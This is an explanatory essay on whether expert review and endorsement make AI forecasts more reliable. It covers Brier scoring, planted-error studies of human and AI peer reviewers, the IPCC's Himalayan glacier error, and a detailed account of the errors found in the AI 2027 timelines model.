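# What expert review and endorsement add to the reliability of AI forecasts

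## What an AI forecast report is and how to tell whether review improved it

An AI forecast report is a published account of how its authors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to develop over a period of years. It may be a story, a quantitative model, a survey or a mixture. Nobody can yet check a claim about 2030, so readers look for other reasons to trust it. Authors often mention that many experts commented on a draft, or print a recommendation from a well-known scientist. Whether such review makes forecasts better is an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to measure forecast quality.

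### Three reports, and what "review" can mean

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, groups forecasts by method. Some forecasters survey experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Other forecasters pool the predictions or bets of large crowds, model how much computing power will be available for training AI systems, or extend measured trends. Others write scenarios, and three of these show how differently authors use outside readers.

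*AI 2027*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI systems surpass all humans at all tasks during 2027, with two alternative endings. The nonprofit reports about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and feedback from more than 100 people. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold, and wrote up the combinations of answers it judged plausible and relevant to policy. It asked 20 experts to comment on its drafts in writing and discuss them, borrowing elements of Delphi, a method in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five contrasting futures, which officials tested in expert workshops and peer review.

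The three differ in what their reviewers could have improved. The AI Futures Project states its goal as "predictive accuracy". The other two organisations declined to say how likely any of their scenarios is, and the Government Office for Science adds that its scenarios are not predictions. In these two cases reviewers made sensible changes to what the scenarios covered, but without probabilities or dates, future events can't be used to score those changes. After peer review, the British officials separated job losses due to AI from the spread of AI use, which they had earlier treated as one uncertainty. The think tank had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but after comments from its experts it added a second ending, a long and cautious rivalry.

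*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for AI of human-level generality, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Scoring the story as the median forecast would therefore use the wrong date.

"Review" covers several very different activities. All three organisations used some form of open comment review, in which authors send a draft to readers, who comment on whatever they notice, and the authors decide what to change. Reviewers can also make their own estimates of the same quantity, which shows how much the estimate depends on who makes it. Delphi adds anonymity and repeated rounds. In structured argument, people who disagree have to answer one another's reasons, sometimes with a prize for whoever persuades or predicts best. An endorsement is a named person's public recommendation, like the one the AI researcher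 Yoshua Bengio gave *AI 2027*. It comes when the text is more or less finished and changes none of its numbers. Scoring a forecast after the event comes too late to improve that report, though it may improve the next one.

### Soundness, accuracy and credibility

A forecast is sound if its data, formulas, code and arguments support its conclusion, whatever happens afterwards. It is accurate if it comes close to what happens. It is credible if readers believe it. People often confuse the three, and a small invented case helps to show how they differ.

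Suppose that the largest AI training run this year used 4 units of computing power and that the amount used by such runs grows fivefold a year. (Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has actually grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.) One analyst multiplies the two figures and forecasts 20 units for next year. A second analyst mistypes the starting figure as 8, takes a growth rate of 2.5 from a bad source, and also gets 20. If next year's largest run does use 20 units, both forecasts were accurate, but only the first was sound, because the second analyst's two errors happened to cancel out.

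If the second analyst's draft goes out for comment, a reader who spots the typing error but misses the bad growth rate will move the forecast from 20 to 10, and a reader who spots only the growth rate will move it to 40. Either reader will have removed a real mistake but made the forecast worse. A sound forecast can also turn out badly wrong, as the first analyst's would if a fire at a chip factory held the largest run to 8 units. If a famous scientist recommends the second analyst's paper, more people will believe it, even though the recommendation does nothing to correct its arithmetic.

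Errors rarely cancel so exactly, and over many forecasts sound reasoning should improve accuracy. But the number of mistakes reviewers found is evidence about how sound the reasoning is, and sounder reasoning may not make a given forecast more accurate.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993) draws a related distinction in weather forecasting between consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster thinks), quality (it matches the observations) and value (it helps someone make a better decision). Quality here means accuracy. Value is closer to the British officials' aim, since they want departments to test policies against futures that may never arrive.

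### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions also comes from the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that meteorologists had been arguing about verification for more than half a century, in part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now carries Brier's name is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes:

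B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both yes and no, which doubles every score, so readers need to know which version each study uses before comparing them.

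The table uses three invented questions, each with a one-year deadline. The last two columns are for a second person, who has no specific knowledge of AI and has only looked up how often similar events happened in earlier years.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Past frequency | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training run at least doubles | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
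| Parliament passes an AI law | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| A leading AI company goes bankrupt | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.137 | | 0.037 |

Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero when p equals q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Murphy calls this match between forecast and belief consistency. Exaggerating to look bold worsens the score on average.

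Calibration is a narrower property. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still nearly useless. If three of ten questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% for five of the questions, three of which resolve yes, and 0% for the other five, none of which do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores better, at 0.12, because they can tell the likelier events from the others. Calibration also takes many questions to judge, since a single event given a 70% chance will either happen or not, and neither result is much evidence of calibration.

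A score means little without a baseline, which is a forecast that anybody could have made without special knowledge. The forecaster's score of 0.137 in the table is well under 0.25 but much worse than the 0.037 that past frequencies alone score. The two standard baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". In AI, "no change" is often far too easy to beat. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time, measured by how long a human would need. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

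A forecast of "no change" made in March 2024 would have been too low by a factor of 180. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the longer-run trend from 2019 to 2025 was a doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend over those 23 months gives about 40 minutes, which is too low by a factor of 18. A report that forecast 2 hours would have been too low by a factor of six, but still much closer than either baseline. A report that forecast 20 minutes would have predicted a fivefold rise, but been less accurate than simply extending the trend.

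### What averaging several estimates does

There is one way of using reviewers that improves on the typical reviewer by arithmetic alone. Ask each for a number and take the mean. If the estimates are x₁ to xₙ, their mean is m and the true value is t, then

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This follows from writing each individual error xᵢ − t as (xᵢ − m) + (m − t), squaring it and averaging over the group. The cross term drops out because deviations from the mean add up to zero.

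Suppose three reviewers estimate that a milestone is 3, 6 and 12 years away, and it arrives after 8. Their squared errors are 25, 4 and 16, which average 15. Their mean estimate is 7, and the squared deviations from it are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. The identity gives the group a squared error of 15 − 14 = 1, which is correct because 7 misses 8 by one year. It guarantees that the mean does at least as well as the average member, with a squared error that is lower by the spread of the estimates, here 14. The mean also beat the best member, who missed by two years, but that was luck.

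The spread is therefore useful, and discussion can reduce it without improving the group's answer. Suppose the same three people talk until their answers are 6, 7 and 8. Each is now closer to the truth, and their average squared error has fallen from 15 to about 1.7, but the group's answer is still 7. If they had instead moved towards the most confident person's view and settled on 3, 4 and 5, the group's squared error would have risen from 1 to 16.

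Two cautions apply to trajectory reports. First, the identity concerns estimates that somebody collects and averages, but readers in an open comment review mostly send remarks, which can't be averaged. Second, the number of readers doesn't show how much their views differed to begin with. The Centre for Future Generations consulted, among others, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Zershaaneh Qureshi, whom AI Futures Project's *About Us* page thanks for reviewing it. Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the RAND study, as did Ajeya Cotra, another reviewer of *AI 2027*. This overlap isn't improper, since the field is small, but averaging does little to reduce errors that reviewers share. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities share social networks and incentives and can make such correlated errors.

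### With review and without it

What one wants to know about any kind of review is the accuracy of the forecasts with it minus their accuracy without it. Because a lower Brier score is better, the sum runs the other way round in practice:

gain from review = B(without review) − B(with review)

If a reader who knows parliament well had persuaded the forecaster to lower the probability of the AI law from 0.6 to 0.4, the squared gap on that question would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.16, and the mean over the three questions from 0.137 to 0.07. The baseline of past frequencies would still have scored better. A review can therefore improve a forecast a great deal and still leave it worse than the baseline, which is one reason to compare the reviewed forecast with both the original forecast and the baseline.

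Hardly anyone observes how much review improves a real trajectory report, because authors publish one version and usually don't release the draft they sent to readers. Comparing reviewed reports with other people's unreviewed ones does not solve this, since authors who consult a hundred readers may be more careful in other ways too. Scoring the early draft beside the final text would be better, but even this can mislead. The Centre for Future Generations first shared its draft in September 2024 and finalized the content in April 2025. In those months it also revised the scenarios to account for news such as the release of strong models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the final text would have differed from the draft even if no expert had replied.

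Resolved questions, whose outcomes are known, are also scarce. Suppose review lowers the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the gain varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average gain over N questions then has a standard error of 0.1/√N, so it takes about 100 questions for the gain to be two standard errors above zero. Those questions also have to be independent. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, most later events depend on AI systems having sped up AI research earlier, so a hundred questions drawn from it may contain only a handful of independent outcomes.

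Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it is a single event that had not occurred when they wrote. They add that forecasts can influence the events they predict by attracting money and talent or by alarming regulators. An endorsement that brings a report more readers could therefore affect whether its forecast comes true without making the forecast any better.

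Without an unreviewed version of the same report for comparison, researchers can test review on a smaller scale. They randomly assign some forecasters to receive review and others to receive none, ask everyone the same short-range questions, and compare the scores a few months later. This measures the gain from review cleanly for those questions, but the result may not carry over to a report on the next decade. Sarma and colleagues explain that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones, and the same may be true of whatever a reviewer adds.

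## How many errors expert readers find

Nobody can rerun a trajectory report without its reviewers to see what difference they made, but medical journals have tested reviewers on ordinary research papers. They deliberately put mistakes into a paper, sent it to their usual reviewers and counted how many the reviewers reported. The reviewers made no forecasts, so these experiments test how well reviewers check a paper's soundness, not whether review makes forecasts more accurate.

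### Planted errors at medical journals

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. The experimenters mainly wanted to test whether anonymity affects reviews, so they removed the authors' names from some copies and asked some reviewers to sign their reports. Neither change made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found.

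In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fake paper about a trial of a migraine treatment, with ten major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The largest experiment took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers each received the same three papers over several months, with nine major and five minor errors planted in each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. They were particularly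 likely to miss errors about the study's context.

The same trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), tested training. After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a day-long workshop, another a self-study package and a third nothing. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, against 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, the averages were 3.18 and 3.37 against 2.71, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. More than 80% of the trainees had expected their reviews to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined this trial with three others on training, mentoring and feedback. It found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though with a wide margin of error.

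These reviewers reported a quarter to a third of the major errors, but they may have been able to find more. One of them explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered a fuller review if the editors wanted one. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers probably stopped once they had enough to recommend rejecting a paper. But an author revising a draft can act only on the errors that readers report, so those are the ones that matter for review.

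### AI systems as error finders

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) have since run the same kind of experiment on an AI system in *To Err Is Human*. They built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 model, in which one step lists possible mistakes and another discards false alarms. It found 60% of the 90 errors they had planted in copies of five AI papers. They then ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed expert review at leading AI venues, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Human checkers examined 316 of these flags and confirmed 263. Most were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a slip in a formula that did not affect the main result.

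Systems tested in 2026 did better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and its best system caught 71.6% of them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, and the best systems found 71% of those in astrophysics and 81% of those in machine learning.

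They also gave each system clean copies to measure false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly wrong, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

These detection rates are more than twice those of the medical reviewers, but the comparison is loose. The AI systems and the reviewers read different papers, and many of the errors planted for the AI systems were local, such as a flipped sign or a number that differs between the abstract and the main text. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that language models may easily notice the kind of errors that language models write.

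Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by sufficient evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed 60% of the time, against 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, although the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those human reviewers.

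Nguyen and colleagues found that humans wrote 80% of the comments about a machine-learning paper as a whole, such as doubts about its novelty, while AI systems wrote most of the comments about calculations, claims and experiments. In a trajectory report, AI systems would probably be most useful for checking the code, the formulas and the consistency of the figures, and human specialists for judging whether the model was a sensible choice.

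### What more readers add

One reader who finds a quarter of the errors sounds inadequate, but authors can ask many readers. If each reader finds a given error with probability p, each misses it with probability 1 − p. If n readers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one reader finds the error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one reader finds it | 3 readers | 8 readers | 20 readers |
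|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 88% |
| 25% | 58% | 90% | 99.7% |

If each reader had the medical reviewers' chance of about 25% of finding the error, independently of the others, at least one of eight readers would find it 90% of the time. With a hundred readers, the chance of everybody missing it would be about one in three trillion.

The chance of finding an error, though, depends on how many people read the part that contains it. If the error is in the code behind a forecast and only three of the hundred readers open the code, the chance of finding it falls to 58%. More than a hundred people gave feedback on *AI 2027*, and outsiders later found errors in the model behind it.

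Zubeldia and colleagues observed partial reading directly. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, could download the works cited in the astrophysics papers but never did, according to the logs, and it found 27% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to fetch and read the cited works, and it found 47%. In machine learning, this requirement made no significant difference, probably because the models had already learned much of the literature in training.

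The formula also fails if some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that half the errors in a report are easy, so that each reader finds them with probability 0.5, and nobody can find the other half. The average reader still finds a quarter of the errors. Eight readers together find nearly all the easy errors and none of the others. That is about 50% of the total, where the formula gives 90%, and another hundred readers would find almost no more.

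Nguyen and colleagues' results give a rough measure of this effect. They ran the same reviewing system with six different language models, which found 71.6%, 68.1%, 55.8%, 52.6%, 45.4% and 33.0% of the planted errors. If the models' misses had been independent, all six would have missed about 0.7% of the errors, the product of their individual miss rates. They actually all missed 16.7%. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since the researchers examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly genuine.

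Litvak's pooled systems missed seven of 100 planted errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion had been removed, and no system flagged its absence. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors. A forecast can have similar omissions, for instance if it leaves out a bottleneck that would slow progress.

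Human readers may share fewer blind spots with one another than AI systems do. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped by 3%, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. A second human would therefore usually add more new points than a second AI system. However, each AI reviewer could raise only five points, which may have pushed them towards the same prominent ones.

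Readers may also defer to the authors or to one another. Some of the BMJ reviewers discovered that the test papers came from published articles and, according to Schroter and colleagues, assumed they must be good. A reader who knows that dozens of experts have already commented might make the same assumption. If that lowered each reader's chance of finding an error from 25% to 10%, the chance that at least one of eight readers finds it would fall from 90% to 57%.

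In open comment review, the chance that an error is corrected is the chance that somebody reports it multiplied by the chance that the authors act on the report. If authors act on two thirds of valid criticisms, eight readers who each have a 25% chance of reporting an error will get it corrected only 60% of the time, and adding readers can't raise that above 67%. Authors do dismiss valid points. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort 283 comments that users of a public AI reviewing tool had voted down. The model classed 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct comments that the author had dismissed, though some of the 63 were minor.

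### The Himalayan glaciers and 2035

In 2007 a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, passed review with a forecast that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if warming continued at its current rate. The IPCC cited a document that had taken the claim from a news report in *New Scientist*, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010). Graham Cogley, a glaciologist who was among the first to point out the problem, believed that the date came from a misreading of a 1996 UNESCO report that gave the year as 2350, according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*. Anyone who followed the references back would have found no scientific basis for the date, so readers could learn that the forecast was unsound without waiting until 2035.

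The InterAcademy Council, which brings together national science academies, examined the drafts and the reviewers' comments in 2010. The Hindu reported that the inquiry found six experts had reviewed the section in the first draft and none had criticised it. If each had had a 25% chance of noticing the problem, there would have been an 82% chance that at least one did. All six could therefore have missed it by bad luck, but the error may also have been hard to see without the source.

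The second draft went to governments as well as experts, and this time reviewers objected. The draft claimed that the glaciers would be gone by 2035, but its next sentence forecast that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year. According to Scientific American, David Saltz, an ecologist at Ben-Gurion University, wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University also questioned the conclusion. Accounts of the inquiry differ on who else objected. Scientific American counted at least three objectors, including the Indian government, while The Hindu reported two comments, neither from India.

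In either case, the authors received the warnings before publication and left the claim in. Carbon Brief quotes the inquiry as concluding that the authors had "not adequately considered" some of the comments. The Hindu reported that the review editors, whose job included checking how authors handled comments, also missed the contradiction. More reviewers would not have helped much at that stage, since the authors already had the objection.

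Cogley proposed that reviewers should have ready access to every source a report cites, which would have made it easier to trace this claim to a news story. Another glaciologist, Georg Kaser, told MIT Technology Review that any one of the many glaciologists who worked on the IPCC's volume on physical science would have caught the error by reading the chapter carefully during the normal review. The claim appeared in a separate volume, written by another working group.

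## AI 2027: what about a hundred readers caught and missed

About a hundred people from AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments commented on drafts of *AI 2027*. Reviewers received a story and, in later drafts, five research supplements, whereas the six experts who first reviewed the glacier claim had one section of a long report to read. One supplement forecast when an AI system would be able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers. In June 2025, two months after publication, an outsider, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, found mistakes in that supplement that none of the reviewers had raised.

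### Who read what

The drafts circulated as shared online documents through many versions. The comments remain private, so outsiders can't tell which changes the readers caused, except for one the authors have described. They asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch to review the timelines supplement, then added FutureSearch as an author and included its forecast beside the two already there. FutureSearch's median was 2032, while the other two forecasters had 2027 or 2028.

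Eli Lifland, who led the modelling, later explained why the other reviewers had added so little to this part. The group sent the supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but Lifland thinks almost nobody looked at it. The group mainly asked FutureSearch to estimate the model's inputs and did not specifically ask for comments on its structure. Lifland estimated that work on the timelines model amounted to about 5% of the work on the story.

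Reviewers may not read everything they are sent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's lead author, told a reader who wanted sceptics to vouch for the work that the sceptic Gary Marcus had read a draft and liked it. Marcus had said he read "a little piece" of it. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says he received the full website, including the supplements. He may never have opened the timelines model, so his approval is not evidence about it.

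By Kokotajlo's account, the group set the story in 2027 because that was his median at the time, not because the model produced that date. They wrote the story and the supplements in parallel. The later modelling helped move his median to 2028, but rewriting the story would have taken too long. He said the group would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The model therefore served as a check on the date, and its errors weakened that check.

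### A task length that becomes infinite

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. That length was 15 minutes at the start, and the model assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the length at which an AI system would count as a superhuman coder. The program then ran many simulations with randomly drawn inputs and adjusted each for how much AI would help with AI research.

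The forecasters gave 45% of their probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The supplement described this rule in a sentence and gave no equation. To get one, write H₀ for the starting length, T₀ for the first doubling time and a for the reduction, here 0.1. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − a), then T₀(1 − a)², and so on, so the time needed for n of them is a geometric series:

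t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n and putting the result into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1. The bracket shrinks towards zero as time passes, so H becomes infinite at t = T₀/a, which is 45 months. After that the formula gives meaningless numbers.

The table compares this curve with exponential growth at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. Both leave out any speed-up from AI helping with research.

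| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curve becomes infinite after a time T₀/a, which does not depend on the starting length H₀. A Reddit user had already changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the simulation still put the most likely arrival of superhuman coders in the middle of 2026. Under the formula, a starting length of 15 nanoseconds grows to 0.8 seconds after 42 months, 19 minutes after 44 months and infinity after 45 months.

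The superexponential curve also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Lifland required a task length of ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but the curve reaches Jurkovic's at about 29 months and Lifland's at about 37. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be 28 months instead of about 8.

But the value of a matters a great deal. If each doubling is 5% quicker, the curve becomes infinite after 90 months, late in 2032. At 15%, it does so after 30 months, late in 2027. The published model drew most of its inputs at random to reflect uncertainty but fixed a at 10% in every superexponential run, with no stated reason. A reader could have worked this out from the one sentence that described the rule, without opening the code.

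At least one person opened the code before titotal's critique appeared. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader describes trying the simulation and distrusting the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero. That reader still missed how strange the curve was, along with a number of the other problems.

### Errors in the code, the text and a graph

The most consequential bug concerned the speed-up from AI. Lifland estimated that AI made software research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. The program had to fill in the values between. If x is the share of the way travelled to the superhuman coder, the published code and the intended rule were:

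published: v = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˣ

intended: v = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˣ

The two rules agree at the start and at the end, but halfway the published code gives 3.06 and the intended rule gives 1.87. titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. For 2022 the model gave a research speed of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. It also implied that research was now 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's estimate in the same supplement was 3% to 30%.

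The text also did not match the code. The authors' preferred version of the model began with the date at which AI systems would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks made by METR. The supplement showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which put that date between early 2026 and early 2027. Instead of this curve, the code used ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves, which in Lifland's case ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors reply that the curve informed these judgments and that the supplement listed the ranges, but accept that the text was unclear.

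titotal made a mistake here too. The critique originally stated that the supplement had left the ranges out, and titotal withdrew the charge when the authors pointed to the table that contained them. Lifland had read the critique for factual errors before it was published.

The third problem was a graph of past and future task lengths that the group posted on the website and social media. titotal showed that the model had not generated the graph. The caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling, while the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had cited new AI systems that fell near the graph's line as support for the forecast.

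Months later, the authors found another bug in the graph that neither the hundred readers nor titotal had caught. Their code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the task length 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the task length, as they had intended. This made the line rise too steeply in 2025.

That bug changes how the first year of results looks. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measured task length grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published line. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the April 2025 model, drawn from the runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, as they do in the story. A reader who trusted the graph would have concluded that AI progress was a third slower than forecast, when on this measure it was keeping up with the story.

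### What the authors conceded, disputed and changed

The authors had offered to pay for useful criticism, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. In their first reply, in June 2025, they said titotal's points would not significantly change their overall median. Lifland later added a note that the points plausibly would.

AI Futures Project gave its full reply in December 2025. It accepted that the speed-up code was wrong, that running the model backwards before publication would have exposed the bug, that the graph should have come from the model, and that the RE-Bench step fitted badly with the rest. It also dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal had pointed out that a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was, so this argument supported slower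 growth.

The AI 2027 team also agreed with titotal that many curves fit the same few measurements. titotal had drawn six, each with a plausible explanation, and their dates for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

They kept the superexponential curve and now think that 45% was too little weight for it. They offer two arguments. First, task length is defined by how long humans take, so an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite task length. If anyone ever builds such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than any exponential. METR's researchers had made the same argument. Second, long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs little more to manage a two-thousand-year one, while going from one minute to two takes more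 specialised knowledge.

They also answered the nanosecond test, arguing that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling time. By that rule, an AI system that starts at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and its doubling time would fall to 4.5 months by the time it reached 15 minutes.

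This is a fair defence of using some curve that eventually becomes infinite, but it gives little support to this particular curve or to 45 months. Lifland tested the curve against his own intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in task length are, without looking at what the estimates implied. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. A single figure of 10% therefore seemed too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was better and equally simple.

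The deepest disagreement is about what such a model is for. titotal thinks that nobody should base important decisions on a model that lacks either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data. The authors reply that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, and the authors would rather that person combined a flawed model with intuition than used intuition alone. titotal would instead choose plans that work under almost any AI timeline. The authors agree, but think this must include planning for a short one.

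The authors added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", corrected the text and revised the graph. A version of the model released in June 2025 treated the parameter *a* as uncertain. Fixing the speed-up bug alone made the simpler model's median arrival date for superhuman coders nine months later. All the fixes together, including Johnson's and a few of the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

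An entirely new model followed at the end of December 2025 and put full coding automation about three to five years later than the April model had.

### Whether the corrections made the forecast more accurate

titotal's criticisms made the model sounder. Whether they also made the forecast more accurate depends on when superhuman coders arrive, and as of December 2026 that is still unknown. It is possible, though, to say what would settle the matter. The medians before and after the corrections were August 2027 and November 2029, and the halfway point between them is about the end of September 2028. If superhuman coders arrive before then, the uncorrected median will have been closer.

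The Brier score gives a similar test. If superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027, the original 55% forecast scores 0.20 and the corrected 30% forecast scores 0.49. If they don't, the original scores 0.30 and the corrected forecast scores 0.09. The correction gives a better (lower) expected score only if the true probability is below 42.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

The authors have moved their dates earlier again since making these corrections. The milestones below differ. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and Lifland considers this slightly less demanding than a superhuman coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" is more demanding because it would replace the researchers too.

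| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo's median 2028, Lifland's 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Newly tested models had continued the faster growth in task length seen since 2024, and METR had improved its test. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

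Lifland's new figure of 4.5 months was the one the original model had used. titotal had criticised it because a recent burst might not last, and argued that a long-range forecast should use the long-run trend, which was then a doubling about every seven months. That is sound general advice, but it would have moved the forecast further from the measurements that followed. In early 2026 titotal still thought METR's plain exponential had held up better than the superexponential curve. One year of data can't do much to settle that dispute, because after 12 months the two curves in the first table are still close, at 1.6 and 1.9 hours.

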